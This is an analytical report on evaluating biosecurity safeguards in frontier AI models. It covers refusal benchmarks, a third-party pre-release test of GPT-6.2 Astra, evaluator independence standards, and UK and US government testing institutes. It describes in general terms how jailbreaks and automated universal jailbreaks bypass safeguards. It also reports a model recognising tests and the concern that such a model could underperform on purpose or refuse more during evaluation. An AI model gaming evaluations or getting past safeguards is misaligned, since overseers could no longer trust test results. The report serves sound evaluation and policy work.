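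The results for individual models also changed quickly. Marshall and colleagues retested four models, and only Opus 4.8's result stayed the same. Gemini improved, GPT-5.5 fell from 67.2 to 52.3 percent, and Grok 4.20 fell from 80.2 to 68.0 percent. A company could pass an annual test and have quite different safeguards two months later, without announcing a change and possibly without intending to weaken anything.

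Trusted access also complicates the combined measure. A version for vetted scientists that behaved perfectly would refuse the 249 most dangerous requests and answer the other 149, scoring 63 percent, below several ordinary public models. Ranking models by that score would penalise a company for doing what GovAI and SecureBio both recommend, so each version needs its own pass mark. Evaluators have mostly focused on the standard public version, according to GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, an October 2026 follow-up on Europe.

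In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) suggests asking what any safety evaluation measured and which claims that supports. BioTIER measures whether a model gives a substantive answer to a direct question. Marshall and colleagues did not score whether the answer was correct or useful, and they did not test long conversations, languages other than English or deliberate attempts to bypass the safeguards. A high score therefore supports a claim about a model's refusal policy, but not a claim that it would withstand a determined attacker.

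GovAI's second recommendation, on how easily people can bypass safeguards, is meant to cover that. Models also differ widely in this respect. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a separate minimum standard, found that the cost of defeating safeguards varied more than a hundredfold across frontier models.

### Safeguard levels and what the tests leave out

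GovAI warns that current tests concentrate on model-level safeguards and miss others that companies rely on. Its *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (August 2026) maps five kinds of practice: filtering the training data, further training of the model, monitoring, access control, and evaluation before release. An evaluator who sends a model a list of questions can learn a fair amount about its training and any filter on its answers, but little about access control or monitoring after release, such as how thoroughly the company checks new customers or how quickly staff read alerts.

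Monitoring can change which filter is better. Suppose staff in the earlier example review every refused request. With filter A, they would have about 50,000 refusals to review, 99 of them dangerous (one in 500), and with filter B about 5,100, 95 of them dangerous (one in 54). A small team might finish reviewing B's refusals and close the worst accounts, but would probably give up on A's.

But B depends more on that team. If someone tries 20 different wordings, each with an independent chance of getting through, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 18 percent with filter A and 64 percent with filter B. The long run of refusals would be easy to spot, but only if somebody is looking. A benchmark that scores each request separately misses both effects.

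GovAI therefore outlines a preliminary framework of questions for evaluating the whole set of safeguards, and sketches how the results could be combined into "safeguard levels". A level would indicate whether the safeguards on a particular version of a model are adequate against a given kind of attacker, since safeguards that stop a novice might not stop a trained virologist with an institutional account.

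Levels would be easier to write into a contract or a law than a page of percentages, but somebody has to decide how to combine the scores for each safeguard. Suppose one company scores 9 out of 10 for refusals, 9 for monitoring and 3 for access control, and another scores 7 for each. Both average 7, but if the lowest score determines the level, the second company ranks far higher. That seems right if an attacker would exploit the first company's poor identity checks, but too harsh if its other safeguards would catch the attacker anyway.

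How safeguards interact also matters. The Frontier Model Forum notes that testing them one at a time helps to locate a weakness, while testing them together can reveal problems in safeguards that work properly alone. It also reports that some developers and outside researchers have begun trying to turn safeguard tests into estimates of the remaining risk. A safeguard level would need something close to these estimates, but the industry still appears to be working out how to produce them.

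A level based only on protection would also have the same problem as single scores. A company could reach a high level by blocking nearly all biology requests, which Anthropic did when it launched Fable 5. The false-refusal rate would have to appear beside the level.

### Training to the benchmark

Once a score affects sales or regulation, companies have a reason to raise it in the easiest way. A company with a copy of the test could train its model to refuse those particular requests while still answering similar ones. But if developers saw that their models answered everything in one dangerous theme and fixed this across the theme, not just for the test requests, the benchmark would have worked as intended.

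SecureBio releases the BioTIER requests only to AI developers and verified researchers who ask for them, but developers have the strongest reason to train on them. Marshall and colleagues acknowledge this risk and have kept back a separate set of requests to detect such training. If a model refuses 96 percent of the requests its developer has seen but only 80 percent of 100 similar requests the developer has not seen, the developer has probably trained the model on the test. With only 100 unseen requests, a gap of three or four points could easily be chance.

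Secret requests don't stay secret indefinitely, because the evaluator has to send them to the company's system, where the company may keep a record. The evaluator needs either an agreement that the company will not store the requests or a steady supply of new ones. New requests make results harder to compare, since a fall in the score from 93 to 90 percent might mean weaker safeguards or a harder test.

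One remedy is to run some unchanged models on both the old and the new test and see how much their scores change. Open-weight models suit this well because a downloaded copy stays the same unless someone alters it. But the best of them refused fewer than half of BioTIER's dangerous requests, so they would be little help in measuring differences among the most cautious models.

GovAI's wider set of measurements reduces the incentive to train models to the benchmark, but doesn't remove it. A model that had only memorised the test would probably do badly when evaluators tried to bypass its safeguards, and memorising wouldn't improve its scores for monitoring or access control. Evaluators also have to agree on how they test. SecureBio, which tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before release, follows AEF-1, a standard that evaluators wrote together. Under AEF-1, SecureBio tests model versions as close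 as possible to the ones customers will get, and also asks for versions without safety filters.

### How much to publish

Detailed results could show an attacker which subjects have weak safeguards. Marshall and colleagues therefore withheld the name of the theme that nearly every model answered. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* addresses the same problem for tests of dangerous capabilities by proposing three tiers of reporting. A similar division could work for safeguards. The public would see the overall rates for blocked requests and false refusals, while AI security institutes and the company concerned would see the results for each subject.

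Publishing even the overall rates would show attackers which model is most permissive, but at present this would help them little because they can easily find a model that will answer. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of the 398 dangerous requests, and adding five more models raised the number answered by at least one model to only 388. Keeping the rates secret would matter more if most developers had strong safeguards and only one or two lagged behind.

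A common standard would also need an owner that companies trust but cannot control. Sentinel Bio and the grant-maker Coefficient Giving funded BioTIER, and several AI companies helped cover development costs. According to Marshall and colleagues, the funders had no role in the design or analysis. International work has started with measuring danger. NTI and Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, have set up a working group with experts from China, the EU, the UK and the US on how to evaluate biological capabilities. In the United States, NIST would be a natural owner because it already has a set of test sequences for DNA screening and is responsible for checking the software. For AI, it would have to replace the test far more often and check several versions of each model.

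## SecureBio's test of GPT-6.2 Astra before release

A common measure of safeguards is still mostly a proposal, but outside testers already examine individual models at companies' invitation. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) summarises one such test, of OpenAI's latest flagship model. SecureBio received access on 26 October 2026 and gave OpenAI its first findings on 30 October. OpenAI sent revised versions on 6 November, SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model on 17 November.

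SecureBio's early findings gave OpenAI 18 days to fix any problems before release. OpenAI would have had four days to fix a problem that was first raised in the final report.

SecureBio tested the model on sets of difficult biology questions, gave it longer tasks to carry out as an agent, measured refusals with its BioTIER benchmark, and had its own virologists question the model by hand. OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance out of the model, but SecureBio chose the test methods.

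### Why SecureBio tested several versions

OpenAI gave SecureBio versions of the same underlying model with different safeguards switched on. An evaluator who sees only the public version can't tell whether a refusal came from the model's training or from a classifier blocking the request, or whether the model could have helped without those safeguards. Removing the safeguards one layer at a time answers both questions.

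The table shows the results on one benchmark of dangerous requests, all of which ask for help in defeating a biosecurity control.

| Version of GPT-6.2 Astra | Biological safeguards in place | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| "Railfree" | None | 0% |
| Classifiers off, early version | Model-level only | 2.1% |
| Classifiers off, revised version | Model-level only | 100% |
| Production (three versions) | Full production safeguards | 100% |

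The railfree version, which OpenAI has not released, shows what the model can do if somebody gets past every safeguard. Comparing it with a version that has only its classifiers off shows how much protection the model's own refusal training adds. In the early version, the training added almost none on this benchmark. Comparing the early version with the production versions shows that system-level safeguards provided nearly all the protection.

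A test of the production versions alone would have found nothing wrong. SecureBio's test of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.5, had a different limitation. SecureBio had access for one week in April 2026, with OpenAI's biological filters off throughout, so the results covered the model's knowledge but not the full protection that customers would get.

### What the Virology Capabilities Test shows

The early version of GPT-6.2 Astra with classifiers off scored about 61 percent on the Virology Capabilities Test, SecureBio's best-known question set, compared with a human expert baseline of 21.6 percent. It scored about the same on a newer edition that SecureBio designed to be harder to pass by shortcuts, so shortcuts probably don't explain much of the result.

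Both scores leave out questions that the model refused. If a model refuses 40 of 100 questions and answers 36 of the other 60 correctly, it scores 60 percent, although someone who asked all 100 would get only 36 correct answers. Leaving out refusals makes sense for measuring ability, because counting them as wrong would understate what a cautious model can do. But the score is then a poor measure of how much help the public version gives, and it can mislead if the refused questions are unusually hard or easy.

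Four versions of GPT-6.2 Astra with different safeguards scored between about 59 and 62 percent. This fits the Frontier Model Forum's caveat that refusal training does not remove a model's underlying ability.

GPT-6.2 Astra scored about three points higher on the virology test than GPT-6 Astra, the previous flagship, a difference of roughly ten of the 322 questions. On SecureBio's other question sets, the new model did modestly better on human pathogens and worse on molecular biology and highly specialised biology. SecureBio concluded that the model was not a distinct step up in biological ability. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored about as well on the virology test, so at least two companies now sell models with this level of knowledge.

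Mueller and Donoughe (2026), two of SecureBio's leaders, write in *2025 in Review*, their account of its work, that the link between benchmark scores and real risk is an open question. The model's score is nearly three times the expert baseline, but this does not imply that it would make a novice three times as likely to succeed. The laboratory trial with 153 novices found a much smaller and uncertain effect, though with older models.

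The agent tasks are a little closer to real work. In one, the model had to rebuild published biological AI tools from the scientific papers describing them. The railfree version scored between 77.9 and 106.6 percent, depending on the tool, and in some cases exceeded the published results. The tasks provide useful evidence about what a skilled person could delegate to the model, but they all take place on a computer.

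### The missing refusals

The most important finding was that GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1 percent of the benchmark's requests with its classifiers off. Earlier OpenAI models that SecureBio had tested before release, including GPT-6 Astra, had refused every request under the same conditions. Those results let SecureBio see that the low rate was a change, which is a good reason to have the same evaluator test successive models.

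The model's low refusal rate probably overstates the direct danger somewhat, because the model sometimes replaced the dangerous material in a request with something harmless and kept helping. SecureBio accepts that this can reduce the direct risk but warns that a user might apply the same help to the dangerous material. The model was also quite capable of the task. On the same benchmark, the railfree version scored 69.8 percent, slightly below the 72.8 percent of the equivalent version of GPT-6 Astra.

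Ordinary customers would not have benefited from the weakness, because the production versions refused everything throughout the assessment. It might have helped people who found a way past the classifiers and trusted users for whom OpenAI had switched them off. If someone could get past the classifiers one time in 20, the early version would have helped with about 5 requests in 100. The revised version would have helped with almost none, provided that the method of getting past the classifiers didn't also work on the model itself. For a user with the classifiers off, the figure would fall from about 98 in 100 to almost none.

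A model that refuses all of 100 test requests could plausibly still have a true failure rate as high as 3 percent. After 1,000 refusals in a row, that upper limit falls to about 0.3 percent. Both figures assume that real users phrase their requests much as the tester did. The repair may also have been narrower than a perfect score suggests, since a model can refuse everything on one dangerous subject and answer freely on another. SecureBio tries to prevent narrow fixes by forbidding developers to train on its tests and giving them only summary scores, so they cannot single out particular tasks.

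Even so, the test did what supporters of third-party evaluation hope for. SecureBio found that a safeguard had weakened, the company sent a revised version a week later, and SecureBio tested it before the model's public release. A pledge to keep "strong safeguards" would probably not have exposed the problem, because the production version looked as strong as before.

It is harder to know how much credit SecureBio deserves. OpenAI was running its own tests at the same time and might have noticed the change anyway. The fix also seems to have taken little effort, since OpenAI had a new version ready within a week. So the case doesn't show whether OpenAI would have accepted a long delay or many more false refusals at an outsider's request.

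### What OpenAI reported

OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), its safety document for the model, on the day of release. In it, OpenAI classified the model as High in biology and chemistry under its Preparedness Framework. It also disclosed that it had adjusted the model's refusals of high-risk requests after finding that the model had become less resistant to jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of refusing). *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists this disclosure among the card's main points. The adjustment may include the repair that followed SecureBio's findings, but SecureBio had found a different problem, a version that rarely refused on its benchmark in the first place.

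*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's descriptions of two outside tests besides SecureBio's. Sequitur Research measured how much of a simulated laboratory project, using harmless organisms, the model could carry out by itself. OpenAI conceded that it had no threshold yet for a worrying result. OpenAI also invited two leading experts in pandemic science to use the railfree version in a secure setting and see whether simple, open-ended questions would produce ideas for new threats. They reported that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into anything creative or novel.

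This adds to SecureBio's results, because a model can know a lot of virology and still be poor at inventing threats. But it was a pilot with two experts, and OpenAI withheld the specific findings as too sensitive to publish, so outsiders cannot check the conclusion.

In the system card, OpenAI also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested, which is a problem for every tester. Mowshowitz worries that such a model might deliberately underperform on tests of dangerous abilities. It might also refuse more often in a test than in ordinary use. The early version clearly did not fake good behaviour on SecureBio's benchmark, but a perfect score is weaker evidence when the model can recognise tests.

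SecureBio published its summary on 2 December, 15 days after the release. Until then, OpenAI's own system card was the main public account of the model's safety. Two weeks is a fairly short delay for rivals who might want to know whether OpenAI was keeping its safeguards in place. But SecureBio's results cover only the versions OpenAI supplied before launch.

### The AI Evaluator Forum and AEF-1

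In December 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1 (*Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*), a standard and checklist intended to set out when outsiders should trust an assessment like this one. The forum is a network of evaluation organisations that the nonprofit Transluce founded and chairs (Transluce's *Governance*). SecureBio is a member and helped write the standard.

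AEF-1 covers the evaluator's access, independence, control over the analysis and disclosure. SecureBio explains how it applies each part:

- it reports publicly if it did not get enough access to judge a model;
- it never takes funding that depends on the results, and it lets no AI developer control its work;
- it chooses its own methods and writes its own conclusions;
- it discloses the versions it tested, the dates and the results, and although a developer can ask it to remove confidential business information, the developer cannot remove unfavourable findings.

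SecureBio's full technical report on GPT-6.2 Astra includes a review of the assessment against AEF-1. In the summary, SecureBio says only that it aims to follow the standard, but the facts given there fit the requirements on access and control quite well. OpenAI supplied versions of the model with every relevant combination of safeguards, SecureBio kept control of the methods, and it published a result that OpenAI would probably have preferred to keep private. The weakness of the arrangement is that SecureBio assesses its own compliance with a standard it helped to write.

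Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1 has serious gaps. Its checklist covers whether anyone on the evaluation works for the developer or a direct competitor at the time, but not whether they left such a job last month, consulted recently or have a pending job offer. The journal *PNAS*, by comparison, asks about competing interests from the previous 48 months. In one case that Bak-Coleman cites, METR assessed Anthropic while one of METR's evaluators was discussing a job there, and the answer on the checklist was still "No". METR seems to have disclosed the talks itself, but a less careful evaluator could have given the same answer without disclosing them.

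Another gap matters more for competition between companies, because a test can reassure rivals about one another only if they all trust the tester. AEF-1 bars the company under test from controlling the evaluator, but according to Bak-Coleman it doesn't expressly bar a rival from doing so. The evaluator would have to disclose a rival's shareholding. If company A controlled the body that tests company B, B could dismiss any bad result as sabotage, and customers would have trouble telling whether B was right.

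A few more questions on the checklist would easily close most of these gaps. Banning everyone with past industry ties would exclude many of the few people who know both how to test advanced AI models and how to judge dangerous virology. Requiring disclosure of ties within a set recent period, as *PNAS* does, seems a sensible compromise.

### Money and repeat business

SecureBio asks companies to cover the costs of some assessments and accepts no funding for others, and it promises to disclose which applies in every public report. SecureBio has financial ties to the AI industry regardless of who paid for the GPT-6.2 test. Mueller and Donoughe list a multi-year grant from Coefficient Giving, several grants from the Frontier Model Forum, and contracts for work with the US and EU governments. SecureBio also licenses its evaluations to several leading AI companies and has supplied them with training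 data and lists of dangerous topics for filtering what their models learn.

That work has probably made some models safer, but it also means that SecureBio sells services to companies of the kind it evaluates. In the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 signatories asked that outside evaluators who work inside a company have no other significant commercial business with leading AI companies. SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 from outside, so the condition didn't apply to it. But the reason for the condition, that an evaluator with other income at stake may go easy on a client, applies to outside testers too.

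Future access may influence an evaluator more than money does. SecureBio has tested at least four OpenAI models in 2026, including GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI decides whether SecureBio tests the next one. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 cannot deal with this, since an evaluator may soften its conclusions without being asked. The open letter's signatories want funding that continues after an unflattering result and protection against retaliation. Both would help, but the letter doesn't bind any company to invite the same evaluator back.

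SecureBio's conduct in this case is mildly reassuring. It reported the problem to OpenAI at once and published it after OpenAI had fixed it, so the story also reflected well on the company. A serious weakness that OpenAI refused to fix would be a harder test of SecureBio's independence. SecureBio's rules would let it publish that too, but it might lose access to later models if it did.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, complains more broadly that many of the AI Evaluator Forum's twelve member organisations share a group of donors concerned with AI risk, and that staff move among these organisations and into and out of AI companies. This is a fair reason to want more varied evaluators, but it is a weaker objection to this particular finding. Donors who worry about AI risk would have little reason to want a dangerous model to look safe, and OpenAI had every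 chance to dispute the 2.1 percent figure.

### Tests by invitation

Even if the revised version had also failed, SecureBio could not have stopped OpenAI's leadership from releasing the model. It could only have reported the failure to OpenAI and, later, to the public. The test therefore made a weak safeguard easier to detect but added little to the penalty for having one.

OpenAI also decided whether the test would happen. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) says its members use outside assessment "where appropriate". The Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group, objects in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) that AI safety claims still rest entirely on companies' own tests or on outside testers the companies choose. It proposes a separate body that would accredit and fund evaluators. If that body also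 assigned evaluators to companies, no evaluator would have to please a company to be invited back.

Different companies use different testers. xAI, for example, names LatchBio as an outside evaluator of its Grok models. Unless LatchBio and SecureBio run the same tests on equivalent versions of the companies' models, readers cannot tell from their results whether xAI or OpenAI has the stronger safeguards. SecureBio's question sets are more widely used than its assessments. According to Mueller and Donoughe, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI have all cited its benchmarks in safety documents. But when a company runs a licensed test itself, it chooses which version of its model to test and how much to report.

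Evaluators can test a public model without the company's invitation, as SecureBio did for many of the 52 models in its BioTIER study. But a company that doesn't cooperate can keep them from testing each layer of its safeguards separately. A tester with only ordinary access to GPT-6.2 Astra would have seen it refuse every request on the benchmark, whether or not OpenAI had fixed the underlying model.

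## Government institutes that test models by agreement

SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra because OpenAI invited it. Government testers in Britain and the United States also need the companies' consent. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023, is a research body inside the British government. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of NIST, the standards agency also responsible for verifying DNA screening systems. Both can draw on knowledge that private testers lack, but neither can order a company to change a safeguard or delay a release.

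### How the institutes get access

CAISI works through signed agreements with companies. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that CAISI announced the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. Google, Microsoft, and xAI signed in May 2026. The agreements therefore cover xAI, which is not a member of the Frontier Model Forum, but neither round included Amazon or Meta, which are members.

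NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes fairly generous access. CAISI can test a model before and after its release, and developers frequently supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Experts from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. NIST did not say how many dealt with biology.

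AISI calls its arrangements with Anthropic and OpenAI "ongoing voluntary collaborations". It has far more money than CAISI. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, put CAISI's 2026 funding at about $15 million, including part of a loan, and AISI's at almost six times as much. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, left out the loan and put the ratio at about eight to one. Both comparisons imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million.

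| | UK AISI | US CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of access | Voluntary collaboration | Voluntary agreements, five of them announced by May 2026 |
| Amount of testing | More than 30 systems in its first two years | More than 40 evaluations by May 2026 |
| Yearly budget | Roughly $80–90 million | $10 million, plus a loan |
| Public reporting | General trends and some tests of named models | Mostly stopped in June 2026 |
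| Power to block a release | None | None |

### What a government tester can add

The American agreements allow testing in classified environments. A private virologist can judge whether a model's answer is correct, but usually cannot know what intelligence agencies have learned about past weapons programmes or current plots. For example, a government tester might know that a real group once failed at a laboratory step that looks minor in the scientific literature, which would make a model's solution to it more dangerous than it appears. Such knowledge could also show that an alarming answer would help very little.

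However, the tester may not be able to explain such a finding to the company's engineers, most of whom presumably lack security clearance. The finding would also be hard to write into a shared standard and hard for a company to dispute.

Government testers also have access to decision makers. According to Transformer, AISI works with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI, and its interim director came from GCHQ, the communications intelligence agency. Like SecureBio, AISI can publish a worrying result, but it can also take the result to the people who would have to respond to an attack.

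Because the institutes are publicly funded, they also do not have to sell services to the companies they test. But like SecureBio, they need to stay on good terms with developers to be able to test the next model.

### British tests of biological ability

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers models released up to October 2025. On AISI's open-ended biology questions, people with doctorates or equivalent experience scored 38 percent. The best models scored up to about 61 percent, which is 60 percent higher in relative terms. Models were also up to 90 percent better than experts at troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

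Another of AISI's results is more directly relevant to the Frontier Model Forum's threshold, which concerns help for people with little expertise. AISI asked non-experts to write instructions for a virology procedure, with some using AI and others using only the internet. Those with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing instructions that could work, with a plausible range of 2.8 to 7.9.

A 4.7-fold increase in the odds of success is a smaller increase in the success rate. If 20 percent of the internet group had succeeded (an invented figure), their odds would be 20 to 80, or 0.25. The AI group's odds would be 4.7 times that, or about 1.18, which means a success rate of 54 percent. That is 2.7 times the internet group's rate.

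AISI graded the instructions on a ten-point scale, where a score below five meant that something essential was missing. It also confirmed in a real laboratory that some AI-written instructions could work. A passing score is therefore evidence that the plan is sound, but it doesn't measure whether the plan's author could carry it out. The laboratory trial with 153 novices found a much smaller and uncertain effect. But bad plans had stopped many of those novices, so AISI's result is a reason to expect more uplift from newer models.

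### Stronger safeguards, with large differences

AISI's experts measure safeguards by trying to break them. They look for a "universal jailbreak", a technique that overrides a model's safeguards across a range of harmful requests, and record how long the search takes. They have found one in every system they tested. AISI reports that the time needed to find one for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart.

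Xander Davies leads the institute's red team, its group of simulated attackers. His *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that the time needed to get past safeguards rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months, a factor of 42. It also reports that testers needed about 5 hours to get past safeguards against biological misuse, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. Companies have evidently put much more work into biology than into most other dangers. Open-weight models were 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

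Davies attributes the gains to engineering effort, since more capable models were not much harder to break. Capability accounted for only about 10 percent of the variation in resistance in his data (R² = 0.097). This is encouraging because it means a company can improve its safeguards by paying for the work. It also means that safeguards won't get stronger automatically as models improve, so a company that cuts the budget for them could fall behind quite quickly. This is much of the reason to worry about a race to the bottom.

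A safeguard that takes an expert seven hours to break still gives little protection if the expert can share the result. If one expert finds a universal jailbreak and passes it to 99 other people, the effort averages about four minutes per person. Monitoring and repairs determine how long the jailbreak keeps working, which then matters more than how long it took to find. Expert hours may also become a less useful measure, because in February 2026 AISI announced an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

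The public can't easily learn which companies have the stronger safeguards. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* acknowledges that protection "still varies across companies", but the AI Security Institute meant its report to show trends, not to compare developers. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes a system that eventually gave a tester instructions for making a lethal mixture. The newspaper agreed to withhold the system's name for safety reasons.

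There is a good security reason for anonymity, and it probably makes companies more willing to let the testers in. But it also prevents customers and rivals from learning which company has the weakest safeguards. That matters if companies mainly need assurance about one another. AISI may know what company B is doing, but company A can't tell from an average. AISI could help without naming anyone by regularly stating whether every company it had tested met some minimum. A "yes" would reassure all of them, but a "no" would be harder to handle, since each company might suspect all the others.

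### A repair at OpenAI

In 2025 AISI's testing led OpenAI to change its biological safeguards, and both sides have described the work. OpenAI reported that September that in May AISI had begun testing its safeguards against biological misuse. The tests included the safeguards of ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI classified as High in biology in July, and later those of GPT-5. OpenAI gave the testers unreleased prototypes of its safeguards and versions of its models with some protections removed. AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product, and to others by changing how it enforced its policies or retraining classifiers.

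In *Our 2025 year in review*, AISI's director at the time similarly reported that biosecurity testing with its two main partners, OpenAI and Anthropic, had found dozens of vulnerabilities and led to fixes (Beaumont, 2025). The two accounts are consistent, but the organisations behind them both had an interest in presenting the work as a success. A count of vulnerabilities is also a weaker measure of how much the safeguards improved than refusal rates from before and after a repair, which SecureBio published for GPT-6.2 Astra.

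The case is still good evidence that voluntary testing can improve a safeguard. OpenAI let outsiders examine parts of its defences that ordinary users never see, and it acted on what they found. The testing also helped OpenAI, which had promised strong safeguards for High models and would have been embarrassed if someone else had found the same weaknesses.

AISI can't always check the repair, however. When it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 2026, it took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for hacking requests. OpenAI then made several updates, but a configuration problem in the version AISI received kept the institute from verifying the final safeguards, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The same thing could happen with a biology classifier. Davies described the usual procedure to The New York Times as "They try to fix it, report something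 back to us," but a company's report is weaker evidence than a second test.

### The American framework of June to August 2026

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and a threshold above which a model would count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and the security of sensitive government networks, decides which models qualify. The agencies also had 60 days to develop a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

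An earlier draft, from May, allowed up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. Thirty days would be enough to run a biology test like SecureBio's of GPT-6.2 Astra and make a repair, but even 90 days would be too short for a laboratory trial like the one with 153 novices.

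In July the administration negotiated with AI companies over voluntary standards for releasing new models. The standards would set benchmarks and timelines and clarify who could get access in the United States and abroad, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026).

On 3 August a White House official announced that the tests were ready. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) describes them as cybersecurity tests that measure hacking ability. Days earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems. The official gave no details of the metrics or of how the government would report results. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that the White House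 also withheld the framework document and the starting date. It had still not released the framework by 10 September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026).

This framework almost certainly doesn't cover biology. The June order doesn't mention it, and only hacking ability determines whether a model is covered. Accounts of the finished tests, including *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026), describe them purely as cybersecurity assessments. An unpublished document could contain a section on biology, but the administration has disclosed nothing that suggests it does.

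This gap may not matter much for the leading general-purpose models, since a model that is excellent at biology is often excellent at hacking too, and agencies that had the model for 30 days might test both. But a specialised biological model could be dangerous without ever reaching the hacking threshold. Panjabi wants an agreed trigger for action in biology. The June order created one only for hacking, and it leads only to a request for access. Biological testing in the United States therefore still depends on CAISI's separate agreements.

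### Stopping a release by other means

CAISI can't block a release, and in the June order Trump ruled out using the new framework to create a licensing requirement. But in 2026, according to Transformer, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which took them offline, and later let Anthropic restore access. The administration also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. CAISI seems to have tested the Anthropic model only days before it went offline, but political advisers and cabinet members had much more influence on the decision than CAISI did.

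Such interventions are expensive for a company, but they discourage weak biological safeguards only if weak safeguards make intervention more likely. Suppose the government intervenes against any powerful model with probability r, regardless of its safeguards, at a cost of G to the company. In the two-company example, if its rival keeps its safeguards, company A earns 10 − rG by keeping its own and 12 − rG by dropping them, so it still earns 2 more by dropping them. To change A's choice, the government would have to intervene more often against companies with weak safeguards, which requires a test whose result influences the decision to intervene. CAISI could provide such a test, but the 2026 decisions gave companies little reason to expect that a good result would protect them.

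### Secret findings and a changing mandate

CAISI's position also changed several times during 2026. In April the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, after four days, partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic, his former employer. In May, soon after the new agreements, the Commerce Department deleted a section about them from its website without explanation. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, complained about the resignation in a letter to the commerce secretary. By November the centre had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but still no permanent head. Former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office.

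In June the administration had also told CAISI to stop publishing its findings, though CAISI and AISI still published a joint assessment of a Chinese model's hacking abilities in July. In the *CAISI Letter* (Office of Senator Budd, 2026), Republican senator Ted Budd asked for publication to continue where possible, arguing that open findings help researchers and companies.

Critics quoted in the Associated Press story fear that officials could alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both outcomes are possible, but nobody outside government could tell which had happened unless the centre published its findings. Unpublished tests therefore do little to reassure rival companies.

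The hacking framework has a related weakness. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. Liu wants non-profit research centres that already work for the government, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to check the assessments. They have secure facilities and take no money from AI developers. The same arrangement would suit biology, because a second group with clearance could review the evidence that has to stay secret.

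### What voluntary access has achieved

Supporters of voluntary agreements have a good answer to much of this criticism. Agreements gave CAISI access to unreleased models in 2024, while Congress has still not passed a law on testing them. Developers hand over models with their safeguards removed, and OpenAI showed AISI prototypes it had not yet put into use. A company might be much less open with a regulator that could fine it for each weakness. The Frontier Model Forum gives the same reason for keeping shared warnings separate from mandatory reports. NIST also says the agreements leave room to respond quickly as AI changes. A law that fixed the tests in 2024 would probably have required some that are useless for today's models.

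Comparing the two institutes also suggests that influence depends on more than legal powers. AISI has no more power over companies than CAISI does, yet it appears to have had more influence. According to Transformer, the safety documents for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. AISI's larger staff, larger budget and steadier political support probably explain much of the difference.

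But this reply works best when the company wants to find its own weaknesses. A company that planned to loosen its biology classifier to win customers could decline to offer the new version for testing. Refusing would hurt the company only if people noticed, and they would notice only if testing were routine and public. The institutes could make testing more public without new powers by publishing a list of the models they had tested, with the dates and the kind of access they received. The list would prompt questions about missing models without giving attackers useful detail.

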